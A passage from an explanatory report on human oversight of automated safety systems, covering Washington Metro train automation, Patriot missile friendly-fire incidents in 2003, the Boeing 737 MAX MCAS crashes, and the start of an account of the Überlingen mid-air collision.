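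WMATA had meanwhile been replacing older track circuits with a more reliable model, according to Railway Gazette. This addressed the Fort Totten fault much more directly than manual driving had. An operator stays in the cab, and Mass Transit's *WMATA to begin first phase of automatic train operation on Red Line* reports that operators remain responsible for their passengers' safety. They still drive by hand in bad weather, when trains in both directions share one track, and when people are working on the line. This gives them some practice, but in conditions that leave less room for mistakes.

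The automatic system also made errors. On the first day, some trains ran slightly past their stopping points, a few by as little as a foot. The number of overruns rose, and on 31 December WMATA introduced measures to reduce them. Two weeks later an inspector went to Union Station to check where trains were stopping, as the commission recorded in *ATO Operation, Train Operations, and Station Berthing* (2025). *ATO Training Inspection* (2025) describes an unannounced visit to an operators' class in February to check that the new measures were in place.

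In April the commission held back the other lines because of the overruns, according to WTOP's *Metro gets approval to expand automation to Green and Yellow Lines* (2025). This restricted the function that was making the errors, since ATO controls stopping at platforms. An overrun can leave some passengers unable to get on or off, but it is easy to see, and staff can deal with it before anyone is hurt. The commission approved the expansion in May. The Green and Yellow Lines switched to ATO on 23 May 2025, and the Blue, Orange and Silver Lines followed on 15 June, according to Railway Age's *WMATA Restores ATO to All Lines*.

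The published results come mostly from those first six months and concern where trains stopped. They reveal little about whether the danger that killed nine people has receded, because a train can stop in the right place at every platform even if the track circuits sometimes fail to detect it. The number of trains that disappear from the records, which WMATA began checking twice a day in 2009, would be far more informative.

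## Patriot air defence in the 2003 Iraq war

On the Washington Metro, the switch to manual driving left the faulty train detection in place. The US Army had a similar problem with its Patriot air defence missiles during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado for an enemy missile and destroyed it, killing both airmen. Commanders then added a step before firing to give people a second look. On 2 April, with that step in place, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

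### From radar track to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control station for the crew. When the radar detects an object, the computer follows it as a "track" and estimates what it is from its speed, location, flight path and electronic emissions. The battery also sends a coded radio challenge called IFF ("identification friend or foe"), which equipment on a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. If an object flies like a missile and no answer comes back, the computer may classify it as one.

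The next step depends on the engagement mode:

| Mode | What the computer does | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Identifies threats and ranks them | No missile is launched |
| Automatic | Identifies threats and fires at them | A missile is launched |

The crew can abort an interceptor in flight in both modes. If an operator is slow or distracted, an enemy missile may get through in semi-automatic mode, and the battery may shoot down a friendly aircraft in automatic mode.

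When the first Patriot batteries entered service in 1984, Army guidance was to leave the automatic mode off, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. Engineers had adapted the mode from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates much lower, where friendly aircraft also fly, and early studies found the mode's rules too "brittle", meaning they worked poorly in unusual or ambiguous situations.

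The 1991 Gulf War changed that. Iraq's Scud missiles came in too fast for people to work through each step of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic. The Army was delighted with the results, but scientists argued for years over how well Patriot had performed. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) later reviewed the dispute. Kahn and colleagues report that by 2002 official guidance made automatic engagement the default.

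### The Tornado

For the 2003 invasion, the United States deployed up to 40 Patriot batteries and its allies another 22. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, the batteries' job was to stop ballistic missiles, and they had no assigned role against aircraft. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

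The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the British inquiry's findings. The battery that fired could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. It also lacked the codes for Mode 1, the simpler of two types of IFF that could have identified the Tornado. Its equipment for the encrypted type, Mode 4, was working, but the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, and nothing in the cockpit warned the crew.

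The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when its flight path met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of missile in use around the world. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The battery's crew saw the symbol for a missile coming straight at them, got no answer to their IFF challenge, and fired. They had about one minute to decide. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence. It found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to the American Forces Press Service's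 *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

Accounts differ on whether a person approved the shot. The defence news site Breaking Defense reported that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time. According to the British inquiry, the crew decided to engage and then launched. Kahn and colleagues likewise note that in some of the 2003 incidents a person confirmed an engagement in semi-automatic mode. The inquiry is the better source here because its investigators had witness statements from both countries. If it is right, a person was already involved in the decision to fire on the Tornado.

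### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, following tracks and selecting targets, but no missile would launch until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April two Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala, returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), which draws on Central Command's summary of its investigation, one battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and decided that the missile was heading for it and the unit it was protecting. Each report made the operators more confident that the missile was real.

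Hawley traces the error to radar interference, which had produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare to fire, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. In that mode, returning the launchers to ready caused the first available one to fire. Patriot's newest interceptor, the PAC-3, switches on its own seeker as it nears its target. Because there was no ballistic missile, the seeker found the F/A-18 instead.

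The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, radioed that he could see two missiles. UPI (2003) reported that he was dead six seconds later.

According to Central Command's summary, by contrast, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, another news report on the investigation, adds that soldiers broke standard launch procedures, but the summary gave no details. Central Command said nobody would face discipline. Hawley recalls that an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the engagement after launch, which Hawley thought unfair. Both accounts could be true if senior officers rejected the recommendation.

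### What the second look added

If Hawley is right about the order, the new step failed partly because of its design. The same action made a launcher available and let the computer fire it, so the director approved a launch without realising it. A separate "fire" command would have removed that risk.

It probably would not have saved White. The director and both batteries believed that a missile was coming, so they would almost certainly have said yes if asked plainly whether to fire. In Central Command's version, the centre did mean to fire, and the result was the same. The standby rule gave people a chance to stop the launch, but it gave them no new information that might have persuaded them to do so.

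The agreement between the three posts was weaker evidence than three separate conclusions would have been, because the first battery's report reached the command centre and the later reports reinforced it. The Defense Science Board found that the links for sharing and comparing tracks between Patriot and other air defence systems were "simply not there", so a battery could be largely isolated. The batteries were in contact with others on 2 April, but mostly with people who were making the same mistake.

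One story from the war suggests that a useful second look requires a reason to distrust the screen. Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter, was in a Patriot command post where the operators were watching false missile tracks. According to his account in the AI Incident Database, a technician from Raytheon, which makes Patriot, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" It isn't clear that anyone was about to fire, but the technician had a reason to doubt the tracks. Neither the Tornado battery nor the director on 2 April seems to have had one.

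This is one shooting, and the standby rule may have prevented other mistakes. Nobody has published a count of the false tracks it kept Patriot from firing at. Waiting can help on its own if better information arrives in the meantime, as it probably would have with the Tornado.

### A supervised system that runs itself

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The Army Research Laboratory assigned Hawley to find out what had gone wrong.

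He concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". The operator sees a symbol that already reflects the computer's classification of a track. To disagree with it, she needs to know which kinds of track the computer tends to misclassify, and enough about the surrounding airspace to suspect that this is one of them. Patriot training consisted largely of rote drills, which taught crews how to carry out a procedure correctly but not when to doubt it. After 1991 the Army had also reduced its crews' training and experience.

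An operator with that background can press every button herself without contributing to the decision, much as the planesmen on *Los Angeles* moved their controls to follow a light. "Semi-automatic" describes the equipment accurately, but whether the operator is exercising judgment depends on what she knows and has time to check.

Hawley had warned about Patriot's automatic mode in a 1992 paper, and after the shootings one of the investigators told him that it had predicted everything. This makes him more credible than someone who explained the accidents only afterwards. But he also had a reason to see them as confirmation of his theory, and the British inquiry found a broader set of causes. Crew training was only part of one of the eight contributory factors it listed. Even a superbly trained crew would have had a poor view of the airspace and received no IFF response from the Tornado. However,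 such a crew might have waited before firing, which would probably have prevented the shooting.

Hawley was not confident that more training would solve the problem. By 2017 he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for people who supervise a nearly autonomous weapon, because humans are bad at watching for a rare event over long periods. He thought it might be unreasonable to expect anyone to do this reliably.

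Giving people more of the work does not solve the problem either. The US Navy's Aegis system has automatic functions comparable to Patriot's, but Kahn and colleagues describe a Navy culture that favours human decisions and trains sailors to expect equipment faults. In 1988 the crew of USS *Vincennes*, an Aegis ship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, reported a descending military one. In December 2024 USS *Gettysburg* fired at two US Navy F/A-18s and hit one, whose crew ejected. *Five minutes of chaos* (Marine Corps Times, 2025) reports that the investigation found the ship's captain had "low situational awareness" and also blamed rushed training and failed equipment.

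### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

Patriot did very well against its intended targets in 2003, engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. The Defense Science Board counted eight definite successes and one probable one, and none of the nine caused any damage or deaths. Iraq fired at least six more that the batteries did not engage because of where they were expected to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. The board noted that these missiles were relatively slow and did not break up in flight as the 1991 Scuds had, though other conditions made them harder to intercept.

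Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent were against its own side. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war, so Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties.

These figures look so different because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. Even if the computer wrongly classified only one flight in 10,000 as a missile, 41,000 flights would produce about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. There were many more chances for error than flights, since many batteries could see the same aircraft. The board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions.

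The same symbol on a screen therefore deserved less trust in Iraq than it would have during a mass missile attack, even if the computer was equally accurate in both. Crews who had learned to trust the system without question had no reason to adjust for this.

### Taking away permission to fire

After White's death, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, withdrew their authority to fire without specific permission for each engagement, even in self-defence. Hawley thought this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before a battery can request and receive permission.

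No Patriot fired again during the invasion, and no more ballistic missiles came. The restriction therefore prevented any further friendly fire by Patriot, but its effect on defence against ballistic missiles was never tested. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

Other changes addressed the causes more directly. The head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended checking every aircraft's IFF after take-off and making the Tornado's cockpit warning respond to every type of IFF failure. A working Mode 4 would have prevented the Tornado's misclassification. The Defense Science Board said Mode 4 had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many exercises, and could not understand why nobody had found the will to fix it. The Board also wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft. Better IFF might have done less to protect White because, by Hawley's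 account, the batteries were reacting to a nonexistent missile, which could not send an IFF reply.

The board also called for software, displays and training that would give operators more control. Hawley reports that the Army added oversight of firing decisions, trained crews on situations like those of 2003, and taught them to question the computer's classifications. He thought accepting that the system could be wrong was perhaps the most important change. But training had not become much longer, and crews still moved to other jobs before they were fully proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, the same kinds of mistake continued, especially when events did not follow the script.

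### The cost of holding fire

Hawley wanted to keep the automatic mode. In a saturation attack, where many ballistic missiles arrive at about the same time, operators who insist on approving each shot may be overwhelmed. If six missiles arrive within a minute and a crew needs 20 seconds to assess each one, the crew can assess only three in that time. The Defense Science Board also thought heavy attacks required a largely automatic system, although it considered such a system poorly suited to Iraq in 2003.

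A single missile that gets through can kill more people than both Patriot shootings did. In 1991 a software fault left a Patriot battery at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, unable to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers. During the 2026 war with Iran, a drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait. An Army investigation found that the drone had evaded the defences, according to MPR News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded U.S. defenses* (2026). These cases give some idea of how many people could die if a delay let a weapon through, although neither was caused by a slow human decision. A faster firing mode also does not help against a weapon that the defenders have not detected.

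Another friendly-fire incident occurred in the same war on 2 March, when Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* treated a Kuwaiti Patriot as the likely cause, but sources quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* suspected a Kuwaiti fighter. If those sources are right, the incident did not involve Patriot's automatic mode and was not a repeat of 2003.

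Using automatic fire only against ballistic missiles and leaving slower decisions to people would suit the time available better than one rule for everything, but it would not have prevented either shooting in 2003. White died when batteries in automatic mode for ballistic missiles reacted to a false missile track, and the Tornado crew died after people decided to fire, if the British inquiry is right. The compromise would work only if the system could reliably tell a missile from an aircraft or a false track. Tighter classification criteria, working IFF and better links between batteries would help with that, whichever mode the crew selected.

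## The Boeing 737 MAX and its automatic nose-down trim

The Boeing 737 MAX airliner began carrying passengers in May 2017. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could automatically push the nose down because of one faulty sensor, and it did so on three flights. The first landed safely, but the other two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. As with Patriot, the designers relied on trained people to correct the system's errors, and those people had little time and misleading displays. Regulators grounded the fleet for 20 months, then let it return with MCAS still installed, under much tighter limits.

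### What MCAS was for

A 737 pilot raises or lowers the nose with the control column, which moves the elevators, hinged panels at the back of the tail. The elevators are attached to the horizontal stabiliser, a larger surface. Pilots trim the aircraft by adjusting the stabiliser's angle so that they don't have to keep pulling or pushing on the column. If the stabiliser tilts far enough in the nose-down direction, even a hard pull on the column may not hold the nose up.

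The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Certification rules require the force needed to pull back the column to increase as a stall approaches, but on the MAX it could decrease. MCAS compensated by trimming the nose down. It worked only when the flaps were up and a pilot was flying by hand.

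Captain Dan Carey, then president of the American Airlines pilots' union, stressed a commercial motive. In testimony quoted in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), he said Boeing wanted the MAX to feel like the older 737 so that airlines would spend less on training. This is compatible with the other explanation, since a smaller difference in handling would help Boeing both meet the rules and reduce training.

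MCAS took its reading from one of the two angle-of-attack vanes on the aircraft's nose. Boeing at first limited it to moving the stabiliser 0.6 degrees per activation, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees during flight tests. The US transport department's inspector general found that Boeing had not sent the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certification documents detailing the change, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*. Key FAA certification engineers did not know about the change, although the agency's flight-test staff did.

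### Lion Air 610

On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Denpasar, Indonesia, replaced the left vane on a Lion Air MAX with one that read 21 degrees too high. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, the mechanics' installation test missed the error. On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS repeatedly trimmed the nose down until the crew switched off the electric trim. They landed safely and reported some faults, but did not mention the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, or that they had switched off the trim.

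The next morning the same aircraft took off from Jakarta as flight 610, with 189 people aboard. The captain's stick shaker started as the nose wheel left the runway and ran for most of the flight. The bad vane also corrupted the speed and altitude on his display, so the crew got alerts that the two pilots' instruments disagreed. They also got an alert about the system that gives the control column its feel, and later a voice warning of low airspeed. The AOA DISAGREE alert, which would have pointed to the vanes, did not work on this aircraft.

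The crew treated the problem as unreliable airspeed. When the captain ordered the checklist for that problem, the first officer took 72 seconds to find it and start reading. Meanwhile a controller, who knew only that the crew had a "flight control problem", began giving them new headings, six in less than four minutes.

MCAS first activated when the crew retracted the flaps. It trimmed the nose down for about ten seconds, moving the trim from 6.1 to 3.8 units, where one unit is roughly one degree of stabiliser movement. The crew, who had not been told that MCAS existed, then extended the flaps again, which kept it off for more than two and a half minutes. After they retracted the flaps a second time, MCAS activated 21 times in just over five minutes.

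Each time, the pilots used the electric trim switches on their columns to bring the nose back up, but MCAS could start again about five seconds after they stopped. The flight data imply that MCAS moved the stabiliser about a quarter of a unit a second, while the pilots' switches moved it back about a fifth of a unit a second. A pilot therefore had to hold the switch for about ten seconds to undo eight seconds of trim by MCAS.

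The captain kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet in this way until 23:30:48 UTC, when he asked the first officer to take over. The first officer trimmed up for shorter periods:

| MCAS started | It trimmed down for | First officer then trimmed up for | Lowest trim recorded | Pull on his column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | 8 s | 1 s | 3.4 units | not given |
| 23:31:15 | 3 s | 5 s | 2.9 units | 65 lb |
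| 23:31:27 | 8 s | 2 s | 1.3 units | 82 lb |
| 23:31:43 | 4 s | 2 s | 0.3 units | 93 lb |

By 23:31:46 the aircraft was below 4,000 feet and descending at more than 10,000 feet a minute. MCAS started once more at 23:31:53, and the flight data recording ended a second later. The flight had lasted about eleven minutes. Everyone aboard died, and so did a diver who took part in the recovery.

### The seconds that certification allowed

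Boeing's assessment of what would happen if MCAS trimmed the nose down by mistake depended on how quickly it assumed pilots would react. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* says Boeing followed FAA guidance and assumed a response within three seconds. The House committee cites guidance of four seconds for a runaway stabiliser, perhaps because the longer figure includes time to recognise the fault.

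Boeing rated the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "catastrophic" and has a looser limit. This made a single-sensor design easier to justify. FlyerTalk's *DOT Inspector General Report Highlights 737 MAX Problems* quotes the inspector general as saying that Boeing designed MCAS without a second sensor because its analysis did not find the risk catastrophic. The reaction time was therefore part of the reason the aircraft had so little protection against a bad vane.

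Boeing had evidence against that assumption. In late 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". MCAS as finally built would move the stabiliser about one degree in four seconds, but could complete a full 2.5-degree activation in ten. Boeing noted the test in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that it could find no record of telling the FAA.

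The expected reaction time was only part of the mistake. On flight 610, 14 of the 21 activations in that five-minute stretch lasted five seconds or less, so the pilots were often about as quick as the guidance expected. But the trim switches only interrupted MCAS. To stop it, the pilots had to cut off the electric trim, and they had to recognise a runaway stabiliser to know to do that. Pilots train for a stabiliser that keeps moving, but this one stopped whenever they trimmed against it.

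A 2016 Boeing email described this possibility, that a pilot could "fight the MCAS input and over time find themselves in a large mistrim", but did not otherwise describe it as a safety issue. Boeing assessed repeated activations as no worse than a single one. That would be true if crews fully restored the trim every time. The table of the last minute shows what happened when one crew did not.

### A number for the next crash

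On 3 December 2018, five weeks after the accident, the FAA finished estimating how many more MAX aircraft would crash if Boeing left MCAS unchanged. Its method, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, combines the chance of a fault with the chance that the fault leads to deaths. The FAA assumed a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft and that one crew in a hundred would fail to respond properly when MCAS misfired.

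The FAA predicted 15.4 fatal accidents over the life of the fleet, according to Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019). The House committee puts the deaths at more than 2,900. The committee gives the fleet's lifetime as 30 years, or about one crash every two years, while Marco Eagle and Fox Business' *Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns* give 45 years, or about one every three.

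The forecast depended heavily on the assumption that one crew in a hundred would fail to respond correctly. If every failed response caused a crash, 15.4 crashes imply about 1,540 MCAS failures over the life of the fleet. If one crew in ten failed to respond correctly, the same 1,540 MCAS failures would cause 154 crashes. HSE usually assumes a one-in-ten failure rate for operators responding to an alarm, and these pilots had no alarm for MCAS. When the FAA did its calculation, it knew of two flights on which MCAS had misfired, and one had crashed. Two flights can't establish a rate, but they gave no support to a figure as low as one in a hundred.

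Even the optimistic forecast exceeded the usual limit for catastrophic failures, which is about one per billion flight hours. American Machinist reports that an FAA analysis from between the two crashes found a risk of 2.68 deaths per million flight hours, or roughly 14 crashes per billion hours at about 190 deaths a crash. A Boeing safety board also concluded that a vane error could lead to the loss of an aircraft more often than once in a billion flights, according to its slides in a hearing record published by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020).

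According to AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*, the inspector general's 2023 review of the method found a lack of quantifiable data on human factors, the kind the FAA needed to estimate how many crews would fail. HSToday reports that the review's recommendations included checking whether the method's numerical guidelines still met the agency's needs, and requiring training for the engineers who used the method and the managers who reviewed their work.

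### Why the fleet kept flying

The FAA accepted that MCAS needed a new design but decided the aircraft could fly while Boeing produced one. In November 2018 Boeing officials told the American Airlines pilots' union that the work might take about six weeks. By the time of the risk analysis, the FAA expected the new design by July 2019.

When the FAA's forecast of 15 crashes is spread over decades, a delay of seven months looks safe. At the average rate the FAA predicted, the 387 aircraft that airlines had by March 2019 would have had roughly a 2 per cent chance of another crash in seven months. If one crew in ten failed to cope, the chance would have been nearer 20 per cent. The published accounts do not say that officials made this calculation, but it helps explain why the FAA did not ground the aircraft despite its forecast.

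In the meantime the FAA relied on pilots. Its emergency directive of 7 November listed possible symptoms and told crews to use the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. An FAA manager had removed the only mention of MCAS from the draft. Stephen Dickson, who later headed the agency, explained that an unfamiliar name might confuse a crew in an emergency, when recognising a runaway stabiliser mattered more than diagnosing MCAS. The flight before Lion Air 610 gives his argument some support, since its crew stopped MCAS without knowing what it was.

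Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told Congress that the directive was clearly insufficient. She argued that the symptoms of a bad vane differed significantly from those of an ordinary runaway stabiliser, so pilots would be slower to connect them with the right procedure. The directive also required no training. Boeing described MCAS to airlines three days after the directive came out, and most MAX crews first learned then that the function existed. In 2016, Boeing had asked to leave MCAS out of the flight manual, and the FAA had agreed.

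The agency's senior safety official, Ali Bahrami, later said that the single sensor and other discoveries had not alarmed him, because the cockpit was designed on the assumption that pilots would intervene. In February 2019 he and his colleagues told two congressmen that the Lion Air crash was a "one-off". He said he did not know the details of the risk analysis.

FAA engineers also did not fully understand MCAS until after the Lion Air crash, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, and asked Boeing detailed questions about it only in January 2019. Managers were still reviewing the engineers' report when the second aircraft crashed.

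Dickson told Congress in December 2019 that the FAA had not known the root cause of the first accident when it let the fleet keep flying. He later acknowledged in writing that the FAA had known after the accident that a faulty sensor had made MCAS trim the nose down. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the House report with hindsight and wanted to change the law. But the FAA had the most important facts in December 2018, and its own risk estimate was worrying.

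### Ethiopian Airlines 302

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people aboard. Ethiopian investigators found that the left angle-of-attack vane had failed just after take-off and read an impossible 75 degrees or so, while the right one read about 15. Once the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds. The pilots trimmed partway back up, and MCAS trimmed down again.

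About 35 seconds after the first activation, the first officer called for cutting off the electric trim, as the directive instructed. This stopped MCAS, but it also disabled the trim switches on the pilots' columns and left them only a hand-turned wheel, with which they could not trim. The engines were still near take-off power and the aircraft was flying very fast, which increases the force on the stabiliser and makes the wheel hard to turn. About half a minute before the crash, the pilots apparently switched the electric trim back on and briefly trimmed the nose up. MCAS then trimmed it down once more.

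The crew's handling of their speed probably made recovery harder. Still, they recognised the runaway and disconnected the trim, as the FAA had counted on pilots to do, and took well under a minute. By then the aircraft was so far out of trim that disconnecting the automatic system was not enough. The manual fallback might have worked at a lower speed, but MCAS had acted when they were flying fast and low.

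### The grounding

The FAA did not ground the fleet until 13 March. According to Flying's *FAA Overruled Engineers on Boeing 737 Max Grounding, DOT Watchdog Says*, it was the last aviation authority in the world to do so, and its engineers had urged an immediate grounding because the two accidents looked similar. AVweb interprets the inspector general's findings more favourably, as showing that the agency chose to wait for detailed flight data rather than overruling its staff.

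One engineer drafted an analysis that put the risk at 13 times the relevant FAA standard, according to Airlinerwatch (2023). The agency never finished or reviewed the analysis, because the agency lacked the data. An unnecessary grounding would have kept some aircraft idle for a few days, while wrongly leaving them in service could have led to a third crash. Waiting for the data would have made more sense if the two errors had been about equally harmful.

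The grounding temporarily took the whole aircraft out of service, even though the dangerous function was a small part of its software. The FAA could not simply tell airlines to switch MCAS off, because Boeing had used it to meet the handling rules. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020), the agency then worked with Boeing, foreign regulators and review panels to identify seven safety issues that contributed to the accidents.

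### The limits on MCAS

In November 2020 the FAA allowed the MAX to return once each airline had installed new software and trained its pilots. The main changes to MCAS were:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One vane | Both vanes, and MCAS stays off for the rest of the flight if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more |
| Activations | Could repeat about every five seconds after the pilots trimmed | One for each time the aircraft reaches a high angle of attack |
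| Authority | Up to 2.5 degrees each time, with no limit on the total | Never more than the pilots can overcome by pulling on the column |
| Training | Computer lessons that left MCAS out | Simulator practice that includes a false MCAS activation |

Either of the first two changes would have interrupted the sequence on flight 610. Comparing the vanes would have shown that they were 21 degrees apart before take-off. If the system had activated only once per event, the pilots could have corrected the trim once and then dealt with their other alerts.

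The authority limit matters most if those safeguards fail, because it protects the aircraft whatever triggers MCAS. The old software limited each activation separately. In the last minute of flight 610, MCAS overpowered the first officer's corrections and took the trim from 5.4 units to 0.3, about twice what a single activation could do. The new limit applies to the combined effect, which must leave pilots able to control the aircraft with the column alone. They also no longer need to diagnose the fault within seconds, since pulling on the column will keep the nose up while they work it out.

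If the two vanes disagree, the software can't determine which is right, so it can only switch MCAS off. If both give the same wrong reading, the software won't detect the error. In 2022 Congress required Boeing to add a third, calculated source of angle of attack and a way for pilots to silence false stall warnings like the one that shook the control column for most of flight 610.

The software now also uses both of the aircraft's flight control computers simultaneously, and the FAA tested it repeatedly under simulated failures. The evidence about pilots was less reliable. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, Boeing improperly influenced FAA simulator tests during recertification that measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. This would be a much more serious problem with the old design, which could kill a crew that reacted too slowly. But regulators had again let the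 manufacturer influence the measurement of pilot reaction times, after relying on a misleading one in the original certification.

### The case for removing MCAS

The simplest way to prevent a false MCAS activation would be to remove MCAS. Earlier 737s had flown for decades without it. The new rules also allow a MAX to finish its flight without MCAS, since the software turns it off when the vanes disagree. If the aircraft is safe enough to fly that way for several hours with a known sensor fault, a critic may fairly ask why it needs MCAS on an ordinary day, when the system should hardly ever activate.

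The main argument for keeping MCAS is that flying without it on every flight is riskier than doing so occasionally. MCAS matters only when a pilot flying by hand gets close to a stall. A crew is very unlikely to meet that situation in the few hours after a vane fails, but a fleet of thousands of aircraft will eventually meet it. Without MCAS, the column could feel lighter just when its weight should warn the pilot to stop pulling. Stalls also cause fatal crashes, and a pilot who pulls too far near the ground may have only seconds to recover.

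Boeing could have tried to fix the handling by changing the aircraft's shape, but that would have taken longer and needed its own testing. Regulators could have granted an exemption from the rule on column forces, but relaxing a safety standard would have been an odd response to two accidents.

Removing the old MCAS would have been better than keeping it, because a single bad vane could make a minor handling aid cause a crash. The new limits considerably weaken the case for removal, since pilots should now be able to fly the aircraft after a false activation. The benefit of keeping MCAS is harder to establish, because nobody has published a count of the stalls it has prevented.

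## Failures answered with more automation or tighter limits

Regulators let MCAS return to the 737 MAX with limits that allow pilots to overcome it. In three other cases, a fast failure led to more automation. Pilots must now follow a collision-avoidance computer even when an air traffic controller orders the opposite. On much of the American railway network, equipment brakes a train if its driver misses a red signal. American brokers must have automatic checks that block orders beyond a set limit. The collision-avoidance and railway changes followed accidents that killed 96 people in total, while the broker rule concerns failures whose direct harm was financial.

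### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

Late that evening, a Tupolev 154 carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were converging at 36,000 feet near Lake Constance. Both had TCAS, a system that tracks other aircraft and predicts how close they will come. It first gives a traffic warning. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb or descend. The TCAS units on the two aircraft coordinate so that the crews get opposite instructions. TCAS can't move the controls, so a pilot has to disconnect the autopilot and begin the manoeuvre within five seconds.

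BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident bureau's account, gives the sequence to the second:

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 128 | An automatic alarm warns controllers in Karlsruhe, who then try in vain to phone Zurich |
| 50 | TCAS gives a traffic warning in both cockpits |
| 43 | The Zurich controller begins ordering the Tupolev to descend |
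| 36 | TCAS calls for the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb, just as the Tupolev's crew start down |
| 29 | The controller repeats his order |
| 22 | TCAS calls for the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their descent, but the controller does not hear them |
| 8 | TCAS calls for the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official duties on that flight pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb. The pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot questioned the descent again, but nobody in the cockpit said TCAS should have priority.

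The controller was handling all of Zurich's airspace alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years. He was working at two desks with separate radio frequencies and had been concentrating on a delayed Airbus. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict warning on his radar screen and, for more than ten minutes, the direct phone lines to neighbouring centres. A loudspeaker warning sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room noticed it. The BFU thought the visual warning would have let him separate the aircraft before TCAS had to intervene.

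### Either instruction would have worked

Both aircraft descended, but a simulation by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that they would have passed safely if both crews had followed their first TCAS advisories. The advisories called for vertical speeds of 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. Once both aircraft were moving apart at that speed, they would have gained about 1,000 feet of separation every 20 seconds.

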